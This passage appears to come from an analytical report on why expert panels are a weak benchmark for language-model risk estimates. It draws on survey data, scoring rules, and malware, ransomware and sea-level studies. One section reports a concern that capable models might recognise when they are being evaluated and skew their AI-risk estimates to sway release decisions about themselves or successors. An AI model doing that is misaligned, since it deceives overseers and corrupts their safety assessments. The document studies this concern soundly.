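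average squared error of a and b = (m − t)² + ((a − b)/2)²

The first term is the squared error of the midpoint, and the second depends only on the gap between the groups. On the hardest exercise, the gap is 33.7 points and the midpoint is 54.8%. If the true chance is 55%, each group is off by about 17 points, but the midpoint is almost exactly right. If the true chance is 90%, the gap is the same but the midpoint is off by 35 points.

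### Why agreement sets no limit on error

When two panels agree perfectly, the second term in the formula is zero, but the first term, which measures the error the panels share, can be any size. On the easiest exercise, the groups differed by only 1.3 points, but if the true chance was 50%, both were more than 20 points too low.

Experts can agree closely and still share a large error. Suppose that two experts' errors average zero over many questions, have the same standard deviation s, and have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the difference between their answers is then s√(2(1 − ρ)). If that difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, s is about 3.5 points when ρ = 0 and 25 points when ρ = 0.98.

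| Correlation between the experts' errors | Standard deviation of each expert's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points |
| 0.9 | 11.2 points |
| 0.99 | 35.4 points |

We can't tell from the answers alone which row applies. Someone who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy is assuming that the correlation is low, and needs a separate reason to think so. The best reason would be that the experts used different evidence or methods.

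Organisers sometimes create shared errors. Some participants in the malware workshop said they felt pushed to raise their estimate for each new exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Both groups saw the same order, so comparing them can't show how large this effect was. The organisers could have measured it by giving one group the exercises in reverse order.

Earlier estimates are another possible source of shared error. The briefing materials for the 2022 tournament on existential risk listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%. A participant who answered 5% might have reached that number independently or taken it from the list. Withholding the list until after the first round would not have removed the influence of forecasts participants had already read elsewhere.

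### How wording changes the answers

The lower bound on error also applies when two versions of a question are about the same thing. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues provide several such comparisons in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and gave different versions of the questions to randomly chosen subsets. Because the assignment was random, systematic differences in the answers come from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents.

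Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance for all tasks | Year with a 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
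| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three surveys it was more than 60 years later. If we treat the 2023 figures as best guesses of the two dates, their errors must add up to at least 69 years, so at least one must be wrong by 34.5 years or more.

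Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think more about jobs that are hard to automate. Some people may also see a job as more than the sum of its tasks. None of these explanations would make both dates suitable for the same parameter in a risk model.

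The format of the question also affected the forecasts. For the question about all tasks, half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a year of rapid progress that included the release of ChatGPT.

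A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. It reduces the chance variation from surveying some researchers and not others, but everyone who gets the same version still reads the same wording. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the previous one, so it measured the average answer more precisely, but the gap between the two formats remained.

Answers about extinction varied less. Each respondent saw one of three questions. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, gives their exact wording in its *FAQ*.

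| Event, in brief | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The two sets of answers were similar despite this gap. About 47% of the people who got the first question gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who got the second. People tend to give round numbers, so a few more answers of 10% were enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A difference of four percentage points could be due to chance in samples of this size, although the narrower question also had the higher median in 2022.

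AI Impacts describes a different study that found a much larger effect when researchers changed the format of a question about extinction risk. The researchers gave a group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was about 1 in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude below the 5% median when people answered in percentages. If both formats measure the same belief, at least one median is wrong by a factor of more than 800.

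AI Impacts gives several reasons not to apply this result directly to AI researchers. It knows of only one study that found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also give probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those given by other researchers. That would be surprising if further thought usually led to much lower probabilities.

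Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as the whole sample, 5%. AI Impacts uses this finding to answer the objection that worried researchers were more likely to take part, and it is good evidence on that point. It also shows that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. Such people may have made up a number on the spot from the wording, the format and a general feeling of concern, and another format might have produced a different number.

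This limits how precise an expert panel can be as a reference standard. Suppose one wording of the malware question produces an average of 35% and an equivalent wording produces 50%. A language model that answers 42% is close to neither, but the 15-point difference means that at least one of the human averages is off by 7.5 points or more. Organisers can check for such differences by giving random halves of a large panel different wordings before they compare anyone with it. Small panels of specialists are harder to split, so their organisers need to specify the scenario in detail and test the questions on a few people first. In their later risk models, Murray and colleagues also gave experts more time by running both rounds of estimates asynchronously.

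Repeating the same question is still useful because fixed wording makes changes in opinion easier to see. Under both answer formats, the 2023 forecast date for all tasks was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast, which is good evidence that researchers' expectations had moved. As of late 2026, the 2023 survey appears to be the most recent with published results. AI Impacts conducted another in 2024 and described the results in October 2025 as "coming soon".

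### Paying people to predict one another

People may answer carelessly if nobody will ever check their answers. When there is no outcome to measure accuracy against, organisers can instead pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, as reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian truth serum do.

Reciprocal scoring comes from a 2021 paper by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward the members of each group who best predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to search hard for the truth should do the same, because their best guess about the truth is then also their best guess about the other group's median forecast.

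Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people paid directly for accuracy. They also used it to estimate how different policies would affect Covid-19 deaths, where nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies not chosen. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for their long-run questions, but the experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

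Evidence from questions with known answers shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to work carefully, but not that careful work leads to accurate answers about catastrophes, where forecasters may have much less useful information. The method can also penalise someone who knows more than the others. Suppose a malware specialist has unpublished evidence that the true chance is 50%, but expects the other group to say 30%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, the specialist expects to lose 0.04 by answering 50% and nothing by answering 30%. Similarly, if all the forecasters expect the others to repeat a well-known figure, repeating it earns the best score whether or not the figure is right.

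The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, gives unpopular opinions a better chance. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share who gave your answer / average predicted share for your answer)

prediction score = Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share), summed over the possible answers

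The average in the first formula is a geometric mean. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second, which is at most zero, rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers.

Suppose 100 experts say whether they think the criminals' chance of success is above 40%. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each expert who says yes gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each who says no gets ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority who say yes score higher because their answer is more common than predicted. Everyone's prediction score is about −0.05 because the predictions were somewhat wrong.

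People can't look up which answer will be surprisingly common, so they need a reason to believe that honest answers will be rewarded. Prelec argues that people should treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the chance is above 40% should give a higher estimate of how many others believe it than someone who doesn't. Each person should therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same background beliefs, reason correctly from them, and expect the others to be honest.

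A survey of more than 2,000 psychologists supports the claim about honesty. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2012 that more respondents admitted to questionable research practices when told that truthful answers, as judged by this method, would increase a donation to charity. The share who admitted falsifying data was 1.7% with the incentive and 0.6% without it. But the psychologists knew what they had done. An incentive to be honest can't help the cybersecurity experts in the same way, because they don't know how often criminals' malware works.

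Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to find correct answers. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg tend to predict that others will get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than the group expects. In 2017 they reported that choosing this surprisingly popular answer led to about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote across several kinds of question. The method works if a minority knows the truth and knows that its view is uncommon, but there may be no such minority on many questions about AI risk.

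If every expert shares the same error and predicts that the others share it too, the actual and predicted shares match. Everyone then scores zero, as they would if they all agreed on the correct answer. The method is also poorly suited to specialist panels, because in a panel of five, one answer changes the actual share by 20 percentage points.

### A forecast of opinions reported as a probability

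The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel faced a related problem in 2025. It gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI would outperform any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. It then asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

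This design makes the answer to a vague question scorable, since the organisers can hold the vote in 2030. But in November 2025 they reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Critics pointed out that the panellists had predicted shares of a vote, which can't be converted into probabilities without more information.

Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough that everyone on the panel would call rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to call progress rapid. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the vote on average, but the first sees no chance that a majority will choose it, while the second sees a 23% chance.

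It was also unclear what number a panellist should enter. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that 90% will vote for rapid progress and a 40% chance that 10% will. That person could enter the expected share, 58%, or the most likely share, 90%. Two people with these same beliefs could therefore enter different numbers, and the survey would record a disagreement that didn't exist.

A second criticism was that panellists couldn't answer "none of these", even though the slow scenario already included AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A panellist who expected less progress than that still had to predict votes for one of the three scenarios. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" also covered slower and faster outcomes, but agreed that the published results should have included that qualification.

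By 2 December 2025, the organisers had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. The number was the same, but anyone who had used it to check a language model's 20% probability of rapid progress had been comparing an expected share of panellists with a probability.

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents when they expected a rapid-progress scenario to arrive. Scoring their answers requires people to agree on when the scenario has arrived, which may be difficult. In 2025, some panellists thought the slow-progress scenario had already happened, while one critic thought it described something close to human-level AI.

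## Comparing language-model estimates with expert estimates

A language model can answer a question put to it in the same words as to a panel of experts, and do so within minutes. Researchers who make this comparison usually report how far apart the two sets of answers are. That distance depends on the model's error, the experts' error and the error they share, and researchers can't tell from the answers alone how much each contributes.

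### What the gap measures

Call the true value t, the experts' estimate e and the model's estimate m. Then

(m − e)² = (m − t)² + (e − t)² − 2(m − t)(e − t)

Averaging both sides over many questions gives

mean squared gap = model's mean squared error + experts' mean squared error − 2 × shared error

Shared error here is the average product of the model's error and the experts' error. It is positive when the model and the experts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

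In the example near the start, the true chance was 50%, the experts' estimate was 30%, and the two models' estimates were 32% and 48%. The table breaks down each model's squared gap, in squared percentage points.

| | Model that said 32% | Model that said 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Model's squared error | 324 | 4 |
| Experts' squared error | 400 | 400 |
| Twice the shared error | 720 | 80 |
| Squared gap from the experts | 4 | 324 |

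The less accurate model looks better because it makes almost the same mistake as the experts.

A perfect model would differ from the experts by exactly the experts' own error, so a model that differs from them by less must share some of that error. If the experts are typically off by 20 points (measured as the square root of the average squared error) and a model typically differs from them by 5 points, measured the same way, the model must typically be off by between 15 and 25 points. Close agreement therefore shows that the model is about as accurate as the experts, but it doesn't show how accurate either of them is.

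Comparing models with inaccurate experts can still rank the models correctly if the models' errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. Over enough questions, the shared-error term then averages to zero. The experts' error adds the same amount to every model's average squared gap from the expert estimates, so the most accurate model comes closest to those estimates. But the errors of people and language models seem to be related. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared the two on forecasting and social-science questions with known answers and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompts that told models to focus on factors others may have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

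### The ceiling on correlation

Some comparisons report a correlation instead of a gap. Suppose the experts' estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values. A perfect estimator's answers would equal the true values, so they would also have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts' estimates. If a model's correlation with the experts is higher than 0.6, the model must share some of the experts' errors.

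If a is the model's correlation with the experts and b is the experts' correlation with the truth, the model's correlation with the truth must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The table uses b = 0.6.

| Model's correlation with the experts | Possible correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.58 to 0.94 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |

If expert estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values, a language model whose estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the experts' can't be perfect, while one at 0.6 could be perfect or worse than guessing. Raising a model's correlation with the experts from 0.6 to 1.0 therefore rules out both the worst and the best results. Correlation also ignores scale. A language model that doubles every expert estimate correlates perfectly with the experts, but the total risk calculated from its estimates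 could be many times theirs.

For latent quantities, nobody knows how well experts' estimates correlate with the truth. But experts who hardly agree with one another can't all be close to it, so their disagreement gives some idea of how weak the reference standard is. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, provides an extreme case. Its human raters had a kappa of only 0.17 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), while two leading language models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. Checking one model against the other, as many researchers do because it is cheap, would have led the study to report more than three times the reliability that the human ratings could support.

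### Language models in the malware workshop

Lorenz and Fritz's method, Scalable Delphi, is a two-round Delphi study in which a single language model fills every role. Five instances act as experts, such as a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Another acts as mediator and summarises their estimates and arguments between rounds. The researchers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

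For the malware questions, the roles had the same 25% baseline as the human experts and could refer to their own earlier answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the whole exercise took five minutes and cost $1.69.

GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8 points. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so both models were closer to Group A than Group B was. This comparison depends on which group serves as the reference standard. If only Group B had attended, GPT-5.1's answers would have looked much worse, because they must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B's on average (16.6 minus 5.0).

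Someone who ignored the exercises and gave the supplied baseline of 25% every time would be 22.8 points from Group A but only 6.1 points from Group B. That is closer to Group B than GPT-5.1 came. Researchers who report how well a model agrees with experts should therefore also report how well the baseline agrees with them.

On the exercise that took the fastest team about two hours, the language models' estimates were 51–61%, and the human groups' were 30% and 39%. The experts had noted that this exercise was slow to solve but not especially difficult. The models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of technical difficulty. If so, the experts' knowledge of the task, rather than the size of the gap, is a reason to prefer their lower estimates on this exercise.

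### Probabilities and quantities in the ransomware study

The ransomware risk model gives a broader comparison because it includes both probabilities and open-ended quantities, such as the number of criminal groups. Murray and colleagues compared their nine experts with five roles played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early tests.

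The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Probabilities leave less room for disagreement, since they can't exceed 100% and the experts and the model started from the same baselines. If a baseline is 70%, for example, anyone who thinks AI helps attackers has to choose a number between 70% and 100%, while an estimate of the number of criminal groups has no such upper limit.

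The final estimate is a product of the individual estimates, so these differences compound. If a model is 6% below the experts on each of six steps, the product is 31% lower. If it is 70% below them on just two quantities, the product is 91% lower, or about one eleventh of theirs. In the study, the experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

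Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may be underestimating total risk, but this follows only if the human estimates are closer to the truth, which nobody has established. Extreme values also raised the human average above the 75th percentile of the experts' distribution of total risk, so comparing medians would probably have shown a smaller gap.

Lorenz and Fritz gave the same ransomware questions to their own panels. The table shows the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest exercise, and the last row is the product of the two medians.

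| | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.1's total is 30% below the experts' and Claude Opus 4.1's is 13 times theirs, so language models are not always more cautious than experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which come from the same company, differed from the experts in opposite directions, but the two research teams used different prompts and procedures.

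Giving the same model different roles added little variety to its estimates. In the first round, two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Agreement among five roles therefore mostly reflects the model they share, and their narrow spread is a poor measure of how far the estimate could be from the truth.

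### Smooth and uneven risk curves

Murray and colleagues also plotted total risk against the hardest exercise the AI system could solve. The experts' curve rose steadily, but the language model's was uneven and fell in places as the exercises became harder.

Such a fall is inconsistent with a literal reading of the question. Under the language model's instructions, an AI system able to solve an exercise could also solve all the easier ones, so a more capable system should help an attacker at least as much. The dips may still be informative, because the language model may have responded to each exercise's relevance to the attack, or its judgement of the exercises' difficulty may have been more accurate than the researchers' ranking. For BountyBench, the researchers built that ranking from several language-model judgements and then asked one expert to check part of it.

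The experts' curve may be smooth because they saw all the exercises together, which could have encouraged them to set each estimate a little higher than the last, whether or not they had a separate reason to. Without outcomes, nobody can say that either curve is right. To learn more about what causes the curves' shapes, researchers could show each expert a single exercise chosen at random, so that there is no sequence to follow. They could also repeat the language-model runs to see whether the dips appear in the same places. If the dips move around, they are probably noise.

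The language model also produced a strange result in two of the nine risk models. Its estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 would reduce the expected damage from ransomware against large companies and from espionage by the most capable attackers. Its written reasons mentioned that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. Another cause was the shape of its ranges. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate an average from the lowest possible value, the most likely value and the highest possible value:

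average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a quantity has a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100. The average is about 24. If the language model raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 8 to 16, the average falls to 12. The estimate implies that AI halves the quantity, even though the best guess went up. Checking how the final number was calculated revealed this problem, which a comparison with experts could not have done because the researchers had no human panel for these two risk models.

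### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One disagreement between the models and the human panel in the ransomware study came from the question. According to the background sheet, victims pay in 30% of successful attacks, and the average payment is $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. Four of the five roles in each model's panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the human panel started from $550,000.

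$165,000 is a reasonable answer to the question as written, although scoring the language models by agreement with the experts makes them wrong by a factor of about three. Lorenz and Fritz take the question to mean the amount paid by those who pay. If the risk model accounts for the payment rate in another step, starting from $165,000 would count that rate twice. If it doesn't, the experts' figure overstates the average loss by a factor of 3.3.

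Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question to make the condition explicit, all the roles started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.1's panel also started close to the experts but rose to 1.7 times their figure for the most capable system, so the original wording did not explain that part of the disagreement.

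The feedback round made the original misunderstanding worse. One of Claude Opus 4.1's roles had interpreted the question as intended and answered $575,000. After a summary showed this was an outlier, the role lowered its estimate to $275,000, which fits neither interpretation. The GPT-5.1 role in the same position kept its answer and suggested that the others had interpreted the question differently.

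Written reasons don't always show why estimates differ. Claude Opus 4.1's final explanations left out the multiplication, and the researchers found it only in the model's reasoning traces, the longer working text that it generates before an answer. On the number of criminal groups, both models mentioned the same limits, such as police action and a crowded market, about equally often, but one multiplied the baseline by 2.7 and the other by 17.5. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons from all the panels into 11 types. Once they had accounted for the panel and the question, the types explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates. A model that gives similar reasons to an expert's may therefore still give a very different estimate.

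### Sea-level rise

To test whether the results held in another field, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels at two levels of warming and by four dates between 2050 and 2300. Usable individual answers were available for 14 of the specialists, and Lorenz and Fritz drew random groups of five from these to match the size of the language-model panels.

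For 2050 with high warming, both language models had a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with about 120 for the specialists. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the specialists' median, while Claude Opus 4.1's was much closer. Across the three studies, the models generally agreed most closely with experts near known starting values and less closely on distant or unfamiliar cases. Organisers most need estimates for those cases, since they can often use data to resolve the others.

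The two models' close agreement on 65 millimetres shows that checking one model against another can be misleading. The specialists' median is almost twice that figure. The models may be right, but if the specialists are, both models are wrong by nearly the same amount.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements of the ice made after the specialists had answered. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, depending on the date and the warming. For 2300 with high warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres, even further from the specialists' estimates. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the new figures are more accurate. Still, anyone who scored the model by its agreement with the 2019 panel would have penalised it for using newer evidence.

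### Where shared error comes from

Language models learn from human-written text, including much of what experts read. If the published literature overstates how often phishing works, an expert and a model may both repeat the mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared errors in 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Three models of the GPT-4o generation, made by different companies, had an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated forecasts, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more equally correlated models would never raise that figure above 1.3.

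Spiro also compared the models with the users of Metaculus, a forecasting site. On technology questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the users overestimated the chance of a "Yes" by 25 percentage points, the same as the models' average overestimate on technology questions. Across five subjects, the correlation between the human and model errors was 0.87, which suggests that the models picked up human biases from their training data. However, a correlation this high could be due to chance with only five subjects, and it disappeared on later questions.

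Some of the similarity is unrelated to bias. When an event either happens or doesn't, two forecasters who both say 50% will have the same error, even if 50% was the best possible forecast. The earlier technology set also had only 16 questions, so an unusual number of "No" outcomes would have made both people and models look too confident that things would happen. The result is evidence of shared error, but the correlations probably overstate how much of it comes from shared beliefs.

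Briefing documents are another source of shared error. Researchers usually give the model and the experts the same material to make the comparison fair. If that material leaves out a common defence against malware, both may overestimate the attackers' chances, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Experts can sometimes fill such a gap from unpublished experience, but a language model can do so only if the information was in its training data.

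The supplied baseline may matter most. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that language models, like people, move their numerical estimates towards a value they have just seen. In the ransomware study, 15% of the human experts' written reasons referred to the baseline, compared with 28% of GPT-5.1's and 24% of Claude Opus 4.1's. People may rely on a baseline without mentioning it, though. The human experts also moved towards the panel's average after the discussion, but fewer than 1% of their reasons mentioned that average, compared with about half of the models' reasons.

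As in the malware workshop, comparing the two sets of answers can't reveal an error in the baseline. If 50 criminal groups existed before AI, rather than the baseline's 10, the experts' estimate of 30 and GPT-5.1's estimate of 27 are both below the true baseline, even though they agree to within 10%.

### Language models put existential risk near 10%

When language models share sources, their estimates can look like more independent opinions than they are. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, a question taken from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each available reasoning setting, and Kauk averaged the repeated answers.

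| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models were trained on overlapping data, which probably included the survey and reports about it. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and other answers may have been based on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and that models may lead people to see a consensus that does not exist among humans. Treating the answers as independent gives their 10% average a standard error of only 0.3 points, which probably overstates its precision.

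The researchers' answers are also a poor benchmark for the models. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, so a model's score would depend on which one was used. The typical language model's answer of 10% matches neither. It is within the range of respectable human estimates, but so is almost any other number up to 70%.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model that cost $0.03 per million input tokens put the risk at 7.0%, while one that cost $16 put it at 13.2%. Expensive models are generally more capable, so their higher estimates could reflect better judgement. They could also reflect better recall of published writing about AI risk, or differences in how developers trained the models. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but extended the models' ranges upwards.

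Estimates from models released after early March 2026 were closer together than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with 5.5. This may simply be because the newer models have more training data in common, whereas convergence among experts because of new evidence would be mildly encouraging. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers exclude published estimates from the training data.

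### When AI systems estimate AI risk

Jackson and colleagues raise a concern about "epistemic circularity", because the systems that produce the estimates are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. In the ransomware study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the language-model estimates. Its score on Cybench also helped define what the study counted as the most capable AI of the time, so the model was in effect estimating the danger from a system with its own abilities.

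Circularity could cause errors in several ways. A model's training data mostly describes earlier systems, so it may misjudge what current ones can do. Its developer may have trained it to sound reassuring about AI, or to emphasise the dangers. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models could recognise when they are being evaluated and give answers that serve some other aim. If a model's estimates affect whether its developer can release it or a successor, the model could use them to influence that decision.

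The comparisons so far show no consistent bias toward making AI look safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, including 17.5 times as many criminal groups. A model biased toward making AI look safe would be unlikely to give such a high estimate. But this is only weak evidence against bias, because nobody knows the true numbers, and a bias that appeared only in high-stakes assessments would probably not show up in a research exercise.

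Human panels have a related problem when employees of AI companies estimate the risks of their own products. Organisers can ask those people about their interests and recruit others who have no stake in the result. It is harder to find a language model that doesn't share most of its training data and methods with the model it is assessing. Using a model from another company may help less than one would expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted the same false statement. The models' individual error rates mattered too, so a less accurate model from another family could be a worse check than a more accurate one from the same family.

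The same concern applies to risk models. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several with different structures, and would have more confidence in a result that most of them support. If one language model supplies the numbers for all of them, the results may agree because of those shared numbers. Jackson and colleagues would still allow language-model estimates despite this circularity, especially since suitable experts are so scarce, but they want better validation and procedures that combine automated estimates with human oversight.

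### How to use a comparison

Comparing language-model estimates with expert estimates can catch simple mistakes with very little effort. A language-model estimate next to each answer would probably have flagged the answer of the ransomware panellist who seems to have overlooked a baseline, while that expert could still correct it. An expert can also notice when a model has confused dollars with thousands of dollars. Neither estimate has to be very accurate to reveal a mistake, as long as the mistake is large and appears in only one of them.

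Organisers can also use language models to test the wording of their questions before they recruit a panel. If several runs produce two clusters of answers, as with the ransom question, the wording may allow two interpretations. A pilot like this takes minutes, while rewriting a question after nine specialists have answered it can waste weeks of their time. Models and people misread questions in somewhat different ways, so organisers should still try the questions on a few people.

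The size of a gap between model and expert estimates can help analysts decide where to look more closely, but they should weigh it by its effect on the final estimate. In the ransomware study, a 6% difference in one probability changes the total by 6%, while Claude Opus 4.1 and the experts differed by a factor of 13 on the number of attempts. If analysts can fund only one new source of evidence, data on the number of criminal groups and how often they attack would be more useful than another discussion of the probabilities.

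If organisers investigate only the quantities on which experts and models disagree, they will miss the errors that both share. They should keep part of the budget for quantities on which experts and models agree, and choose some of those at random. For example, a team that can afford trials of five attack steps could pick three where the estimates differ and two where they match. If the trials contradict the matching estimates for those two steps, the team has reason to distrust the other estimates on which experts and the model agree.

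## Testing language-model estimates without an expert answer key

Trials of attack steps are slow, and researchers will never run them for most quantities in a risk model. They therefore also check whether a language model lacks a property that any reliable estimator must have. These checks need neither an observed outcome for the quantity being estimated nor a panel of experts. Similarly, we can tell that a thermometer is broken if it gives the same reading in ice water and boiling water, even if we don't know the temperature of the room.

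Lorenz and Fritz base their evaluation on two necessary conditions and would disqualify a model that failed either one. First, on similar questions with known answers, the model's estimates must follow the true values, and its stated ranges must contain the truth about as often as their confidence level implies. Second, its estimates must change sensibly when someone adds or removes relevant evidence. Other researchers have tested whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, and whether answers stay the same when only the wording or the underlying model changes.

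Passing a test is stronger evidence that an estimator is reliable when fewer unreliable estimators would pass it. Suppose an estimator has a 50% chance of being reliable, and reliable estimators always pass. If half of unreliable estimators would also pass, a pass raises the chance that this one is reliable to 67%. If only one in twenty would, a pass raises it to 95%.

Language models have failed tests of this kind. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour tested nine models on simulating people's answers to opinion surveys. They checked the answers for logical consistency and for agreement with what stakeholders expected. No model passed the whole assessment, even with fine-tuning.

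### Predicting hidden benchmark results

Lorenz and Fritz's proxy task was to estimate hidden results on three hacking benchmarks, which supplied 73 success rates. BountyBench supplied 30 because it scores ten AI agents separately on finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws. Cybench supplied 20, and CyberGym, in which agents try to exploit 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, supplied 23. A panel of five roles was given descriptions of the agents and all the other results, and the researchers averaged the five estimates.

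Estimates from the two frontier models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual rates. Their mean errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

A model fails this test if it does no better than such a simple rule. The open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick did worse on Cybench, with a Brier score of 0.170, than the four other models in the study, which scored about 0.146. The difference implies that Maverick's estimates had a root-mean-square error of at least 15 percentage points, so the test can distinguish a weak estimator from a strong one.

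Correlations need more careful interpretation than errors. Suppose three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%. If we hide each score in turn and estimate it as the average of the other two, the estimates are 40%, 35% and 15%, which have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true scores. Hiding a high score always lowers the average of the rest, so beating this rule on correlation means very little. On BountyBench, by contrast, guessing the average for the type of task reaches a correlation of 0.79, because most agents are much better at repairing flaws than at finding them. The language models' correlations on BountyBench are less impressive by comparison.

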